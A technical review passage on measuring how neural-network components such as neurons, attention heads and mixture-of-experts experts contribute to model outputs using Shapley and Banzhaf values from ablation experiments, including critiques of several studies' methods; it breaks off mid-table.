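The scores are concentrated, but more than 60 per cent of the total lies outside the top three layers in every model. Similarly, in the unit with one strong input and eighty weak ones, the weak inputs had tiny individual scores but together accounted for most of the Shapley–Shubik credit.

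The highest-scoring layers are all near the input. Removing just one of them could reduce a model to random guessing, while removing any other layer had little effect on performance. These layers are therefore necessary both individually and jointly. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they are sufficient.

Their shares only approximate shares of the Shapley total, because they never removed more than four layers at once, and always neighbouring ones. They acknowledge that the limit of four inflates the scores but argue that it preserves the ranking. In a weighted voting game, that limit alone would not reverse the order of any two players, but in other games it can. Sampling only neighbouring layers could reverse the order even in a weighted voting game, because a layer's score then depends partly on which layers are next to it.

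### Multiperturbation Shapley Analysis

Dixit and colleagues estimate Shapley values by averaging over randomly sampled orderings, a method they call Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis. The value of a coalition can be a single number or an entire output. In a network that generates faces, for example, they score each filter separately for every pixel. When the researchers removed a group of filters that drew teeth, the network still produced realistic faces, but with closed-lip smiles.

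Their simplest experiment used a network with 200 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it in three ways, ten times each. Two of these used regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. An L1 penalty is proportional to the size of each weight and pushes many weights almost to zero, while an L2 penalty is proportional to the square of each weight and mainly shrinks the largest ones. The researchers then scored the neurons by zero ablation and removed either the 40 with the highest scores or the 160 with the lowest.

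| Training | Accuracy without the top 40 | Accuracy without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | about chance | unchanged |
| No penalty | about 50% | slightly lower |

Removing the bottom 160 neurons leaves only the top 40, so the last column is a keep-only test. In the regularised networks, the top 40 are jointly necessary and sufficient, and most of the other neurons have scores near zero. This is the clearest case in which scores concentrated in a few neurons correctly indicate that the computation is too.

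In the network with no penalty, the top 40 neurons are nearly sufficient, since accuracy falls only slightly when the others are removed. But the other 160 still classify half of the digits correctly on their own, compared with about a tenth by chance, so the two groups can perform much of the same classification. A reader who saw only the result of keeping the top 40 could wrongly conclude that the other 160 contributed nothing.

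### An entropy measure of distributed computation

Dixit and colleagues summarise how evenly a network spreads its work with an Index of Distributed Computation, which is based on entropy. If cᵢ is the Shapley value of neuron i, the index is calculated in two steps:

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

The first step squares the scores, so that negative ones count as much as positive ones, and converts the squares into shares of their total. The second computes the entropy of those shares and divides it by its largest possible value for N neurons. D is 1 if all the neurons have scores of the same size and 0 if only one neuron has a nonzero score.

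D was lower in regularised networks than in unregularised ones. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which is nearly a straight line. In every type of network, D fell as the researchers added neurons.

Squaring the scores has a large effect on D. In the unit with one input of weight 20 and eighty of weight 1, the weak inputs hold 75 per cent of the Shapley–Shubik index. With squared scores, the strong input accounts for 90 per cent of the total and D is 0.18, which suggests a highly concentrated computation. Without squaring, D would be 0.88. D can therefore be low even when weak components make a large combined contribution.

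Dividing by log N also makes networks of different sizes harder to compare. If 40 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, D is 0.94 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.70 in one of 200. Some of the fall that the researchers found could therefore come from adding idle neurons, even if the number of contributing neurons stayed the same.

Neurons with large weights did not always have high Shapley values, just as voters with many votes do not always have much voting power. In unregularised networks with about 50 neurons, barely enough for the task, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was stronger in larger networks and in regularised ones.

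### One dominant expert in Mixtral-8x7B

Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two experts per layer for each word or word fragment. They sampled 1,000 orderings and tested nine tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, identifying each of five languages, and naming capital cities. The test sets were small, with 30 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 15 sentences per language. The calculation took almost nine days on a single graphics processor.

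One expert stood out on every task. Removing it alone cut average accuracy by 16 points from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. Within that layer, the expert was therefore necessary for full performance and sufficient on its own.

The researchers then tested their arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems they had not used for scoring. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of the problems.

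- Removing the five lowest-scored experts cost about 4 points.
- Removing the 70 lowest-scored experts cost 14 points, and removing just one high-scored expert cost about as much.
- Removing the 40 highest-scored experts reduced accuracy to zero.

The top 40 experts are jointly necessary for these problems. But the study reports no control that removes 40 random experts, so some of the damage could come from losing nearly a sixth of all the experts. The study also doesn't show that the top 40 are sufficient. Even with 186 experts left, the model had lost more than a fifth of its original accuracy, so the low-scored experts did contribute as a group.

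*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the dominant expert. Su, Li and colleagues searched for experts with extremely large outputs, without using Shapley values. In Mixtral they found only expert 3 of layer 1 (counting from zero), which appears to be the expert that dominated the Shapley scores. Its largest output was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert. Removing it cut accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3 to 24.3 per cent, and average accuracy on nine tests from 67.8 to 49.4 per cent. Removing an expert at random made almost no difference.

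According to Su and colleagues, the extreme outputs persist through the later layers and create attention sinks, which are positions in the text that attract a large share of many heads' attention. When the researchers removed these experts, the attention sinks collapsed. The dominant expert in Mixtral therefore resembles the indispensable component described earlier, an early part of the network whose output many later parts need. It scored highly on addition, capital cities and languages because it supports a mechanism that the model uses for every task, so its high score on addition does not mean that it performs addition.

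The mechanism found in Mixtral also appears in another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where removing three of the 6,144 experts cut accuracy on GSM8K from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent. The dominance of a few experts in these models cannot be an artefact of Shapley sampling, because a different method found these experts and single-layer removals confirmed their role in producing the extreme values.

### Attention heads that help one language and harm another

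In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2023) used Shapley values to find attention heads that hurt a model's performance. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 heads, on tasks in English only. One task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each language, they measured accuracy on 512 examples and subtracted the accuracy with every head removed, so the empty coalition had a value of zero. They removed heads in random orders by zero ablation, stopping each order once fewer than half the heads remained.

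Their goal, unlike Neuron Shapley's, was to remove every head with a negative score, so their search stopped measuring a head as soon as the sign of its score was clear. On XNLI, they removed four to nine heads, depending on the language. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 points over 15 languages, with gains ranging from 0.37 in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese. Removing the same number of heads at random usually lowered accuracy.

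The scores were similar across languages, except that one head had a positive score in Swahili and a strongly negative score in the other 14 languages. Removing the heads that scored negatively in English worked about as well for most languages.

On a second task, labelling parts of speech, seven of 13 languages had no heads with clearly negative scores. Chinese had 18 such heads, and removing them raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6 per cent.

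Held and Yang also removed heads in order, starting with the lowest-scored. Accuracy on XNLI stayed above the full model's for the first six removals. Averaged over all numbers of removals, it was 5.8 points higher than with random removal. Many individual heads had scores close to zero, but the top 28 heads were far from sufficient, because the model performed little better than chance once more than 80 per cent of the heads were gone. They did not remove the highest-scored heads first, so their results do not show whether those heads were jointly necessary.

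### Attention heads and grammar

Grammatical rules offer a more detailed test, because a model might use different heads for different rules. Fekete and Bjerva (2025), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored the 144 heads in each of two English language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They used 67 sets of sentence pairs, with each set testing one grammatical construction, and trained a small addition to each model to pick the grammatical sentence in a pair. For each construction, they calculated Shapley values from 100 pairs held out of training, again using zero ablation and stopping once fewer than half the heads remained.

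This gives each construction a list of 144 scores. Fekete and Bjerva sorted the lists into ten groups by similarity, and six largely matched between the two models. The groups often followed linguistic categories. One was mainly sentences with words like "ever", which usually need a negative or a question, and another was mainly sentences with words like "himself", which need a matching noun.

To check whether the scores reflected something the model used, they removed a construction's top ten heads from BERT and measured accuracy on every construction. If related constructions share heads, accuracy should fall most on constructions in the same group. It did so significantly for three of the six groups. Two of the remaining groups had only two constructions each, too few for a reliable test. The last group covered "islands", phrases from which a question word cannot move, and showed no significant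 difference.

This control is stricter than removing random heads because the comparison heads also scored highly, but for other constructions. In the three successful groups, the top ten heads matter jointly, and more for related constructions than for others. The researchers conclude that grammatical knowledge is often strongly localised. However, they did not test whether the ten heads are sufficient, so much of the processing could take place elsewhere.

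As Fekete and Bjerva removed more of the top heads, average accuracy fell in a nearly straight line. Additive contributions would produce this pattern, whereas a single threshold unit would keep working at first and then fail abruptly. But an average over 67 constructions would also look smooth if each failed abruptly at a different point. They also warn that zero ablation may itself cause some of the measured damage.

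### Shapley-style scores without ablation

Some recent methods use the name or formula of the Shapley value without switching any component off. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a way to choose which experts to delete from a language model by recording which ones the router selects together. The method uses the router's behaviour to assign a value to each observed combination, then divides that value equally among the experts in it. This avoids the computation needed for repeated ablation, but according to the paper it is not meant to recover exact Shapley values. The scores describe how the model uses its experts, but do not measure how removing them would affect the model.

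*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small 22-layer language model, on 500 GSM8K problems. For each problem, the method records the positions to which each head pays most attention. A coalition's value is the joint entropy of its heads' records, which measures how varied they are across problems, not whether the model answers correctly.

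Computing exact Shapley values would require the entropy of every coalition of heads in a layer. The approximation uses only single heads and pairs:

φᵢ = Hᵢ + ½ Σ I(i; j), summed over the other heads j in the layer.

Here Hᵢ is the entropy of head i, and I(i; j) is the mutual information between heads i and j, or how much one reveals about the other. The highest scores were in layers 8 to 16.

The plus sign in this formula contradicts the paper's general definition, which makes the pair term negative. The sign matters most for redundant heads. If two heads are identical and each has an entropy of 1 bit, their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so each should get half a bit. The published formula gives each 1.5 bits, so duplication raises a head's credit when a Shapley value would lower it. Correcting the sign fixes this case but not larger groups of identical heads. In a layer of 32 identical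 heads, each should get 1/32 of a bit, but the published formula gives 16.5 bits and the corrected one gives −14.5.

The number of problems may also limit the results. In BERT's first layer, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the value the calculation would give if each head produced a different record for every problem. In that case, the figure would depend only on the number of problems and not on what the heads have in common.

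The study did not remove any heads from TinyLlama, so its scores do not establish that any head in that model is necessary or sufficient. It tested removal only in GPT-2, an older language model. Removing the lowest-scored 20 per cent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When the study removed 12 per cent or fewer, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less.

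## Banzhaf-style scores from random ablation

A Shapley method that removes components one at a time passes through many coalition sizes in a single run. A Banzhaf-style method fixes one keep rate, ablates random sets of components at that rate, and compares the results with and without each component. The experimenter has to choose the rate, and a poor choice can leave the scores with almost no signal.

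### Game Theory Assisted Pruning

In 2023, Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues compared the Shapley value, the raw Banzhaf value and a biased Banzhaf value on the same networks. Their method, Game Theory Assisted Pruning, shrinks a trained network by keeping only its highest-scored neurons, without retraining it. To choose the keep rate for the biased version, it looks for the point at which the network's output becomes most erratic:

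1. Delete a random fraction q of the neurons.
2. Delete each surviving neuron with probability p.
3. Run what is left on a random input. Repeat many times and record the variance of the outputs.
4. Set p equal to q and find the value at which the variance is largest. The keep rate is 1 minus that value.

A network tolerates random deletions only if it has redundant parts, so the peak should indicate the size of the smallest sub-network that still works. The researchers call this the critical size.

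In LeNet5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the variance peaked at a deletion rate of 0.775, which gives a keep rate of 0.225. However, neurons were deleted in two rounds at that rate, so only about 5 per cent were left at the peak. The biased scores came from sub-networks more than four times that size. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues offer the rule only as a plausible guide, and a lower keep rate might have worked better.

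The experiment kept LeNet5's convolutional layers intact and scored the neurons after them. In one-shot pruning, which scores every neuron once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, the biased Banzhaf value did best. The Shapley value did worse than that but better than choosing neurons at random, and the Banzhaf value at one half did poorly. That poor result fits the variance measurements. With p and q both at one half, a quarter of the neurons remained and the output was still fairly steady, so including each neuron with probability one half would rarely produce a coalition in which a single neuron mattered. The 101-input unit gave an equally weak signal when its quota was far from half.

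Iterated pruning removes a few of the lowest-scored neurons, scores the rest again, and repeats. The biased version did worst of the three with this method. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that coalitions near the critical size are less informative about the effect of removing a few neurons. Another likely reason is that pruned neurons never return, so the keep rate applies to a shrinking network. When 45 per cent of the neurons remain, a fair coin leaves 22.5 per cent of the original number, the critical size, while the biased coin leaves only 10 per cent.

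A third procedure, iterated building, starts with no neurons and adds the highest-scored ones in small batches. It always keeps the neurons already chosen when it scores the others.

| Procedure | Accuracy at the critical size | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot pruning | 58.5% | 5.5 points |
| Iterated pruning | 87.1% | under 2 points |
| Iterated building | 91.6% | 1.2 points |

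All three procedures keep the same number of neurons, so a set of that size can classify more than nine digits in ten, but the top neurons in a one-shot ranking classified fewer than six in ten. A one-shot score measures each neuron's effect among random sets of other neurons, so it can give two near-duplicates equally high scores even though the second adds little once the first is present. Iterated building avoids this because a duplicate of a chosen neuron gets a low score in the next round. When the top-scored components fail a keep-only test, a different set of the same size may still pass.

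On LeNet5, the method beat two standard pruning methods, which remove the weights with the smallest magnitude or the smallest product of weight and gradient. It also beat them on two small text classifiers, one for news topics and one for emotions. The Shapley value did better than the Banzhaf value on the text classifiers, so no index was best on every model.

The method did slightly worse than the standard approaches on AlexNet, a much larger image network. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues could not score all of AlexNet's neurons together with any precision, so they scored each layer separately with the others intact and used weight sizes to decide how many neurons to keep in each layer. They suspect that inaccurate estimates were one cause of the weaker results. When they sampled from the whole network at once, the scores were noisy and the pruned networks did worse.

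### Component attribution by regression

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, scored tens of thousands of components at once with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It produces a separate set of scores for each input:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, and set their weights to zero.
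2. Run the network and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival.
3. Repeat tens of thousands of times.
4. Fit the formula b + Σ wᵢxᵢ to the margins, where xᵢ is 1 if component i was working and 0 if it was not.

The coefficient wᵢ is component i's score. Every run helps estimate every coefficient, and the margin can show effects too small to change the network's answer.

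If each component stayed on independently, these coefficients would be biased Banzhaf values, apart from sampling error, as with the additive fits described earlier. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) allows each component its own keep rate. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses a keep rate of one half for every component to estimate raw Banzhaf values from a small sample of coalitions.

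COAR doesn't quite meet the independence condition, because it ablates the same number of components in every run. This makes little difference when comparing two components. Under either design, the gap between their scores is the average change in the margin from having the first component on and the second off, instead of the reverse. In an image network with 22,720 filters, keeping each filter independently with probability 0.95 would leave about 21,584 on, typically varying by about 33.

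The fixed number does matter for the total. If we add 1 to every coefficient and subtract 21,584 from b, the formula's prediction for each run stays the same. The data therefore determine the differences between the scores but not their common level, so a component's share of the total has no meaning.

A design that keeps the same number of components in every run cannot detect credit that all components share equally, which is the extreme case of diffuse computation. For example, the earlier unit fires when at least three of its five inputs are on. If exactly three are on in every run, the unit always fires and the regression finds no effect of any input. If each input were instead kept independently with probability 0.6, each would score 0.35.

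### How well additive scores predict ablations

Shah and colleagues test their scores by predicting the margin after new random ablations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual margins when the new ablations were the same size as those used to fit the scores.

| Model | Components scored | Fraction ablated | Runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
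| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the additive scores explain roughly two-fifths of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest comes from interactions and some from estimation error, since the ResNet-50 experiment had only four or five runs per coefficient.

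Leave-one-out scores had a correlation of only 0.34 on ResNet-50. They measure each filter's effect in the intact network, while COAR measures it with 5% of the filters missing, so even this small change in keep rate may matter. But the comparison favours COAR, because it fits its coefficients to the same kind of ablation that the test uses.

The researchers kept the ablated fraction low so that the damaged networks would still behave like the originals. Removing 15 per cent of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of the two ResNets, though not that of a vision transformer. They scored ResNet-50 twice, once with 5 per cent of its filters ablated and once with 10 per cent. The 5 per cent scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, while the 10 per cent scores were better for large ones. Biased Banzhaf values at keep rates of 0.95 and 0.90 can therefore differ in practice,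 even though the network is mostly intact at both rates.

The effects were easier to predict when Shah and colleagues halved the activations of ResNet-18's filters instead of zeroing them, and the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions up to 40 per cent. Some of the non-additive behaviour under zero ablation may therefore occur because zeroing is a more severe intervention.

The researchers also used the scores to edit models by removing a few components. They compared each component's scores on examples where they wanted to change the model's behavior with its scores on other examples, and removed the components whose scores differed most.

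- Removing three ResNet-50 filters changed its answer on a photograph of a ballpoint pen from "keyboard" to the correct one.
- Removing eight filters cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent and left overall accuracy intact.
- A ResNet-18 had learned to label any image with a small blue square as an aeroplane. Removing 25 filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37 to 84 per cent.
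- In a classifier that detects blond hair, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on blond men from 47 to 85 per cent, but overall accuracy fell by 5 points.

The 25 filters were jointly necessary for much of the blue square's effect. The ballpoint pen case is weaker evidence of concentration, because when two classes have almost equal scores, a few filters can reverse the answer even if thousands contributed to both scores.

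The location of the selected filters also depended on what they were selected for. More than a quarter of the filters that corrected individual ResNet-50 errors were in three layers near the output. Neuron Shapley's top filters in Inception-v3, which it scored by their effect on overall accuracy, were mostly in early layers. An edit that corrects the error on one image has to avoid filters that are important for classifying many others.

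### Interactions between attention heads

An additive score misses interactions, and Butler and colleagues measured how much this matters for attention heads in Llama. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from early layers (1–3), middle layers (14–16) and late layers (30–32). For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded accuracy on 120 history questions, keeping another 111 questions for testing.

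All heads outside the group stayed on, so about 95 per cent of the model's 1,024 heads were working in a typical run, even though the keep rate within the group was one half. This disturbed the model much less than switching off half of all its heads would have. The experiment cannot detect interactions between groups, such as those between early and late layers.

Butler and colleagues fitted two models to these runs. LASSO, a linear regression, gives each head one coefficient and sets many of the small ones to zero. Their own method, ProxySPEX, fits many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients for single heads, pairs and larger sets. They used each model to choose which heads to keep, with the best of 5,000 random subsets as a baseline.

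The next table shows the ProxySPEX results. Spectral energy is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the constant term, which equals the variance of the fitted accuracy over random subsets. The last column lists the gains in test accuracy that Butler and colleagues mark on their conference poster.

| Layers | Energy from single heads | From interactions within a layer | From interactions across layers | Gain with 50%, 66% and 83% of heads kept |
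|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 11%, 2%, 4% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 6%, 1%, 5% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1%, 3%, 3% |

The first-order coefficients determine the raw Banzhaf values, so those values explain about four-fifths of the fitted variation in the early layers but only half in the late layers. In the three-input unit with weights 2, 1 and 1, they explained 73 per cent.

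The ablation method may account for part of the within-layer share. After zeroing some heads, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. If 16 of a layer's 32 heads remain, each one's output is doubled. The effect of one head then depends on how many others in its layer are on, even if the rest of the model only adds their outputs. But the same scaling applied to all three groups, so it doesn't obviously explain why the share rose from 8 to 39 per cent.

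ProxySPEX chose better sets of heads than both baselines in every comparison, which is evidence that the interactions are real. But many of the gains are small. One test question is worth 0.9 points, so a gain of 1 to 3 points means only one to three more correct answers.

The largest gain was in layers 1–3, even though interactions had the smallest share of the energy there. These results can be compatible because the shares do not measure how much accuracy varied in total, so a group whose heads barely affect accuracy could still have a high interaction share. Pruning also depends on finding one good set, while the energy describes an average over all sets.

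### What one score per head leaves out

Banzhaf scores don't distinguish two heads that can substitute for each other from two heads that are both necessary. If an output needs at least one of the two heads, each is critical only when the other is off, so each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2. If the output needs both, each is critical only when the other is on, and the value is again 1/2. Removing one head while the other stays on destroys the output only in the second case.

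An interaction score can distinguish these cases. Marichal and Mathonet trace the usual definition to Owen, who averaged the following quantity over coalitions S that contain neither i nor j:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction index for two heads is −1 when either head is enough and +1 when the output needs both. Negative values indicate redundancy and positive values indicate cooperation. Spectral energy uses squared coefficients, which removes the sign, so the 39 per cent in Llama's late layers could reflect redundancy, cooperation or both.

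Interaction scores also depend on the keep rate. In Marichal and Mathonet's example, three voters decide by majority, and the third votes yes with probability p. The interaction between the other two is 1 − 2p. They are substitutes if the third voter usually votes yes, because one more vote is then enough, but both are needed if the third usually votes no. When p = 1/2, the two effects cancel and the pairwise interaction is zero, so the dependence of each voter's influence on the others appears only in the three-way term. Measured pairwise interactions between heads could therefore change if the experimenter ablated a tenth of the heads instead of half.

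### The noise argument for the Banzhaf value

The main theoretical argument for using a fair coin in machine learning comes from research on training data. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia treat training examples as players, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained only on its examples. Training involves random choices, so the same coalition gives a different accuracy each time a model is trained on it.

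This randomness can make the scores unreliable. Wang and Jia scored images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next.

They explain the difference with a theorem. It applies to pairs of players i and j for which v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) averages at least τ over the sets S of each size that contain neither player. A score's safety margin is the smallest amount of noise in the coalition values that could reverse the order of at least one such pair. The amount of noise is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions.

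Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. For n players, this margin is 2^(n/2 − 1) times that of leave-one-out. With 96 players, the number of heads in one of the Llama groups, the ratio is about 10¹⁴. The Shapley value's margin is only about 67 times that of leave-one-out.

The proof depends on how each score weights coalitions. For any semivalue, the gap between the scores of two players, i and j, is a weighted average of differences between coalitions' values. An adversary can reverse the players' order with the least corruption by targeting the coalitions with the largest weights. For leave-one-out, only two coalitions matter, the ones missing just i or just j. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so an adversary would have to corrupt a very large number of them.

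The huge factor depends on measuring noise by adding up the errors over all coalitions. If we instead use the largest error in any coalition, every semivalue has the same margin, τ/2. The weights in each average sum to 1, so for any semivalue we can erase the gap between i and j by lowering every coalition that contains i but not j by τ/2 and raising every coalition that contains j but not i by τ/2. The Banzhaf value is therefore better protected against large errors in a few coalitions, but not against moderate errors in all of them.

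The theorem also concerns worst-case noise. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu tested noise that arises in practice and found that a biased-coin version was sometimes more robust than the fair-coin Banzhaf value.

### From training data to components

The theorem applies to any cooperative game, including one played by neurons or heads, but it is less useful there.

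The safety margin addresses noise that is mostly absent here, because a trained network normally gives the same output each time for the same input and the same set of zeroed components. Resample ablation and the choice of test questions add some randomness. But much of the uncertainty in component scores comes from sampling a few thousand coalitions out of a vastly larger number, and the safety margin doesn't cover this because it is defined for scores computed from every coalition.

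Wang and Jia also show that, with a fair coin and one shared batch of runs, the number of runs needed to estimate every score to within ε grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, divided by ε². This is an advantage over estimating each score separately. But the effects may be so small that measuring them still takes many runs. In the 101-input unit with a quota of 67, each raw Banzhaf value is 0.0005, and 1/ε² for an error of that size is four million.

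The assumption about τ is a more serious obstacle. It requires one player to be better than the other, on average, at every coalition size. That is plausible for training data, because a model trained on half of the examples often still works. But removing a random tenth of Inception-v3's filters ruins it, so when only half the filters remain, swapping one for another should change almost nothing. τ would then be close to zero, and so would the guaranteed margin. The Llama experiment is closer to the training-data case, because the rest of the model stays on.

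### Stable rankings and correct ones

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. For example, ranking neurons by their position in memory would give the same list every time, regardless of how much each neuron contributes to the model's output.

In their experiments, Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples in each of 13 datasets, then flagged the 10 per cent with the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, about 22 per cent of the examples flagged using the Banzhaf value were mislabelled, compared with 15 per cent for the Shapley value and 10 per cent expected by chance. The Banzhaf value had the best average result among seven methods on six of the 13 datasets. On a fraud dataset, however, the figures were 47 per cent for the Banzhaf value and 65 per cent for the Shapley value, even though the theorem gives the Banzhaf value the larger safety margin on every dataset.

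Other studies of training data help explain the stability. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that Banzhaf rankings changed least on almost every dataset when the measure of performance was switched. On Titanic passenger data, the measures agreed most closely about medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* tested different ways of handling very small coalitions. This choice moved many examples far up or down the Shapley ranking but hardly affected the Banzhaf ranking, which gives those coalitions little weight.

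The Banzhaf value also gives little weight to very large coalitions, including those closest to a network in normal use. In the unit with one input of weight 20 and eighty of weight 1, a few hundred fair-coin runs would rank the strong input first almost every time. That ranking would be correct for half-ablated units, but removing the strong input from the intact unit would not change its output.

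Testing whether a ranking is correct requires the kind of ablation it is supposed to predict. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues ran such a test by pruning LeNet5 in one shot. The fair-coin Banzhaf value selected worse sub-networks than the biased version and the Shapley value, even though it has the largest safety margin of any semivalue.

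## How sampling, metrics and estimators can concentrate the scores

A study may report a few dominant components because the network itself is concentrated. But the keep rate, the metric, the replacement value, the estimator or the presentation of the results can also produce or exaggerate a short list. Experiments on trained networks have shown directly that a replacement value can make a component look dominant. The evidence for the other causes is less complete, and some of it is only arithmetic.

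### The keep rate

A score from half-ablated networks measures what a component does when many of the others are missing. Suppose an output needs a signal that can come from component A alone or from a team of ten weaker components that works only if all ten are on. At keep rate t, A is critical unless the whole team is on, so its average effect is 1 − t¹⁰. A team member is critical when A is off and the other nine members are on, so its average effect is t⁹(1 − t).

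| Keep rate | A | Each team member | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.039 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 (Shapley) | 0.909 | 0.009 | 91% |

A dominates the raw Banzhaf and Shapley scores because the team fails if any member is missing. In the intact network the team is complete, so removing A changes nothing.

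Scores from trained networks also depend on the keep rate. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for GPT-2 with 2.5 per cent of its components ablated. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.83 when they ablated 5 per cent and 0.89 when they ablated 1 per cent, so the effects were closer to additive when fewer components were ablated.

No single keep rate suits every network. Ghorbani and Zou found that SqueezeNet breaks down after losing about 20 per cent of its filters at random, compared with 10 per cent for Inception-v3. A keep rate of 0.85 would therefore break Inception-v3 but not SqueezeNet.

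The same problem can arise within a network. When Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues deleted neurons from AlexNet, they estimated a larger critical size for the convolutional layers than for the fully connected ones. A single keep rate could put one type of layer near the point of failure, where individual components are often critical, and leave the other far from it. Most of the top scores would then come from the first type, even if both mattered equally in the intact network.

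These experiments show that scores change with the keep rate, but not that a low keep rate has concentrated the scores in a trained network. An experimenter can check for this by plotting the unnormalised scores at several keep rates, including some very close to 1. If the intact network depends on a component, that component's effect stays large as the keep rate approaches 1, while A's effect falls to zero.

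### Accuracy and graded metrics

Removing a component affects accuracy only if it changes the model's top-scoring answer, but it can affect the margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer even when the top-scoring answer stays the same.

Suppose one strong component adds 3 to the margin on every prompt, and forty weak ones add 0.2 each. The strong component supplies 3 of the total margin of 11, or 27 per cent. An experimenter removes one component at a time and records the fall in accuracy. Removing a component causes an error only on prompts where the intact network's margin is below that component's contribution, which is 3 for the strong component and 0.2 for a weak one.

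| Intact margins, spread evenly | Errors from removing the strong component | Errors from removing one weak component | Strong component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 10 | 30% | 2% | 27% |
| From 1 to 10 | 22% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy gives the same shares as the margin if enough prompts are close to the boundary, but weak components score zero if the network is never that close to an error. Ablating other components as well reduces this problem, because it lowers the margins and makes more answers depend on a weak component. Small test sets make the problem worse, since an effect of 2 per cent on 120 questions is only two or three answers.

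Research on training data gives some idea of how much the metric can matter. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* compares rankings of training examples under two measures of a classifier's performance, accuracy and the F1 score. The F1 score ignores correctly classified negatives, so the two measures can give different results when one class is rare. The next table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

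| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

When examples in the credit data were scored by Shapley value, those that ranked high under accuracy tended to rank low under F1. Shapley rankings were steadier than Banzhaf rankings on only one of the study's eight datasets, Pol.

These results concern training examples, and both metrics depend only on the final answers. The closest evidence for components is the weak correlation Ghorbani and Zou found between accuracy scores and attack scores. The claim that accuracy concentrates component scores more than a margin does is therefore still an inference.

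The check takes almost no extra compute, because an experimenter can record both accuracy and the margin during the same ablation runs. Since semivalues are additive, the experimenter can then compute the scores for any weighted mix of the two without further runs.

A graded metric, such as a loss or a margin, can also exaggerate concentration because it can change by any amount on a single prompt, whereas accuracy can fall by at most 1. If removing one component makes the output nonsensical on a few prompts, those prompts can outweigh thousands of small, useful contributions elsewhere in the average. Reporting the median effect across prompts beside the average would reveal this.

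### The replacement value

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a few internal values that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta language model, they found at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in a layer's output for a short sentence. They overwrote these values only in the layer where the values first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally.

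| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | 36.75% |
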